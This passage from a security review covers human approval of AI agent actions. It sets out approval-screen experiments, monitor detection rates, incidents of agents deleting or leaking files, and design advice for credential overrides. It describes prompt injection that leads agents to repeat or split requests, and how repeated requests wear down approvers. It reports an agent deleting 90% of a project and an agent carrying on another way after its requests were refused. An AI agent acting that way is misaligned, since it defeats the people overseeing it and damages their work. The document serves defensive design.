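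The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The screens gave progressively more help:

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
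| Exact action | The actual details of the call, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the ledger shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The ledger does not include a violation label, so the reviewer still has to compare these facts with the instruction about summary totals.

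Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the ordinary prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have prevented no more of them than a plain log with the same facts. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the ledger.

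The extra information also led people to refuse more legitimate work, with benign approvals falling from 91.7% to 85.8%. Decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with the ordinary prompt, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. It might be reasonable to ask users for this much effort twice a day, but not every minute.

A credential broker could not produce the ledger by itself. It can show the exact action it has blocked, but people shown only that action approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. To explain where a file came from, the broker needs a record of the agent's earlier steps, made by software that the agent cannot alter. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor and tested it separately on 120 scripted violations. It detected 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. The ledger's summary would omit any violation that the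 monitor missed, and the researchers did not test whether people notice when a summary is wrong or incomplete.

When the monitor blocked actions without asking anyone, it prevented most of the harm. With an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, unauthorised actions occurred in 52 of 120 attacked runs without the monitor and in six with it. The agent completed four fewer of 120 benign tasks with the monitor than without it. This suggests that software should refuse whatever it can recognise as forbidden, and ask a person only about actions it cannot classify.

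Real users might judge requests better or worse than the volunteers did. The volunteers had nothing at stake, and they might look harder at a request to use their own GitHub token. But half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious, whereas a real user may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one. People did much worse in the comparison with Claude Code's auto mode, where they missed most of the planted commands.

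### Why people approve carelessly

Such experiments measure how often people make mistakes but reveal little about daily work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time.

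The interviewees described several causes. One stopped paying attention because the requests all looked alike, and another had too many to go through. Others approved requests because they were in a hurry or trusted the sandbox to contain any damage. One complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

About 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These answers are encouraging for overrides, because a request to go outside a credential's binding should be both unusual and plainly consequential if the binding already covers the agent's normal work. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may overstate how careful they are.

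For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures in user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports had both problems.

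Approval prompts were often uninformative because they showed a command instead of its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. Prompts can also offer far more permission than the task requires. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, the prompt included an option never to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can write to. Another user turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

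These reports cannot show how often approval prompts fail, since people rarely report prompts that worked. They do suggest that many users who approve carelessly are reacting to a badly designed system. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the commercial agents they examined tended towards extremes, either asking the user very often or leaving decisions to an automatic reviewer that the user could neither inspect nor control.

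### What happens when the agent asks again

An attacker who controls an agent may not need the user to approve the first request. If the user approves each bad request independently with probability *p*, the chance of approving at least one of *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with repeated injection attempts. The table applies this formula to the best and worst screens in Hossain and colleagues' study.

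| Bad requests | Ledger, *p* = 0.242 | Ordinary prompt, *p* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 55% |
| 2 | 43% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 94% | More than 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a user is more likely to approve at least one of five bad requests shown on the best screen than a single bad request shown on the worst. Limiting how often the agent can ask for approval may therefore matter as much as improving the screen.

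A user's decisions on repeated requests are not independent. If 24.2% of users approved every bad request and the rest approved none, five requests would succeed no more often than one. Someone who has understood and refused a request will probably refuse an identical one, so the 75% estimate is likely too high for an attacker who simply repeats a request. It may be more accurate for an attacker who varies the request each time, and too low if the user gets tired.

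Repeated requests are already a common attack on logins. Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by tapping a notification on their phone. According to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an attacker with a stolen password can send hundreds of these notifications in a short time, until the user accepts by accident or to make them stop. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept such a request on the first try. If that chance stayed the same for every request, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 63% chance of having at least one accepted.

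Microsoft responded by making users type a number from the login screen into their phone, and by showing them where the login came from and which app it was for. Weinert reports that together these measures eliminated the attacks in studies of live customers. The number works because someone who did not start the login cannot see it. Showing more context would also help with an agent's override, but the number would help less, because the user did start the agent and a malicious request can come from the same session as a legitimate one.

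### Tests closer to a credential override

None of the studies above tested an override of a credential binding, and no published study appears to have measured how often people wrongly let an agent use a credential outside its permitted scope. The closest evidence comes from tests of related decisions.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested ConLeash, a program that asks the user again when an agent goes beyond what the user has already approved. For example, a user can let the agent search one project folder, and ConLeash will ask before the agent searches the whole home directory. Of the 16 people in the study, 13 said they normally choose "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. The study compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts on six tasks, four of which involved an agent going beyond its permission. People chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3%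 of decisions with ConLeash, and a lasting permission for the whole tool in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts. This shows that people will use narrow permissions if the screen offers them, but not whether they correctly refused the agent's attempts to go further.

A larger experiment tested whether people send credentials to the right place, though without an agent. Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, studied a planned European phone app that holds digital versions of official documents. In a simulation, 1,002 people decided whether to give a document to a website. They made mistakes about 15% of the time without help and about 7% of the time when they saw experts' recommendations. About a third gave a shopping site proof of their bank account because they thought it could be used to pay.

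The same researchers found that almost nobody in a separate survey said they would give medical records to LinkedIn, but about 31% of people agreed when the site asked for them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and some interviewees specifically ruled out passwords and tokens. These survey and interview answers may not predict what people will do when an agent asks for access during a task.

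An experiment with security keys came closest to an attack on domain binding. A security key is a small device that confirms a login, and its response works only at the genuine website, so a phishing site cannot reuse it. But websites also offer weaker login methods in case someone loses the key. *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* describes a fake Google login page that steered people towards one of these methods. The page fooled 55% of participants without breaking the key's binding to the domain.

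Password managers have a similar weakness. A user can tell the program to associate a saved password with a phishing site, so *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) rates their protection against phishing as only partial.

### Designing an override for people who make mistakes

A person who approves a quarter of bad requests still protects better than a hijacked agent, which would approve all of its own. But a binding with no override would refuse every bad request, so each override a developer allows adds some risk. The evidence suggests several ways to keep that risk small.

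#### Ask rarely

The binding should cover the work the developer expects, so that the agent asks for approval only when it needs to do something unexpected. Some actions need no request because the user can undo them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them all at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But a broker cannot hold back the effects of a request once a service has acted on it, and a leaked token cannot be made secret again. Requests for approval should be saved for actions the user cannot undo.

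#### Limit repetition

After the user refuses a request, the broker should reject any repeat of it for the rest of the task without asking again. It should also count similar requests, since injected text can lead the agent to change a repository name or split one action into several. Several refusals in a row are a reason to stop the agent and check what it has been reading.

Users should also be able to specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. One of their interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. A broker should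 therefore not automatically widen a binding because the user has approved similar requests before.

#### Show the exact consequence

The override screen needs to show the authentic details of the request, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest adding the user's original instructions and relevant earlier steps. In the example/lexer case, the screen could show that the developer asked for a fix in example/parser, that the agent wants to write to a second repository, and that it decided to do so after reading a README by an outside contributor. The screen should also flag any text from a private file in the proposed change, and any content whose source the broker cannot determine.

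#### Leave some uses closed

The broker should not offer an override for uses where a legitimate need is so unlikely, or a mistake so harmful, that the risk is not justified, such as sending a GitHub token to a host that GitHub does not run. If GitHub did change its domain, the developer could confirm the change independently and update the binding outside the task. A single write to another of the developer's own repositories is a better candidate for an override, because legitimate work can easily require it and the developer can inspect the change first.

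In Yan's study, fixed prohibitions (rules set to "never") blocked 31 excessive actions but also 11 that the user's tasks required. Such rules are easier to get right when they are specific, such as a ban on sending one particular file outside the company. Li and colleagues let people write specific prohibitions in ordinary language, and ConLeash enforced them even if the user had granted a broad permission elsewhere. It correctly applied 45 of 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret, so anyone who writes a rule in ordinary language should check how the software interprets it before relying on it.
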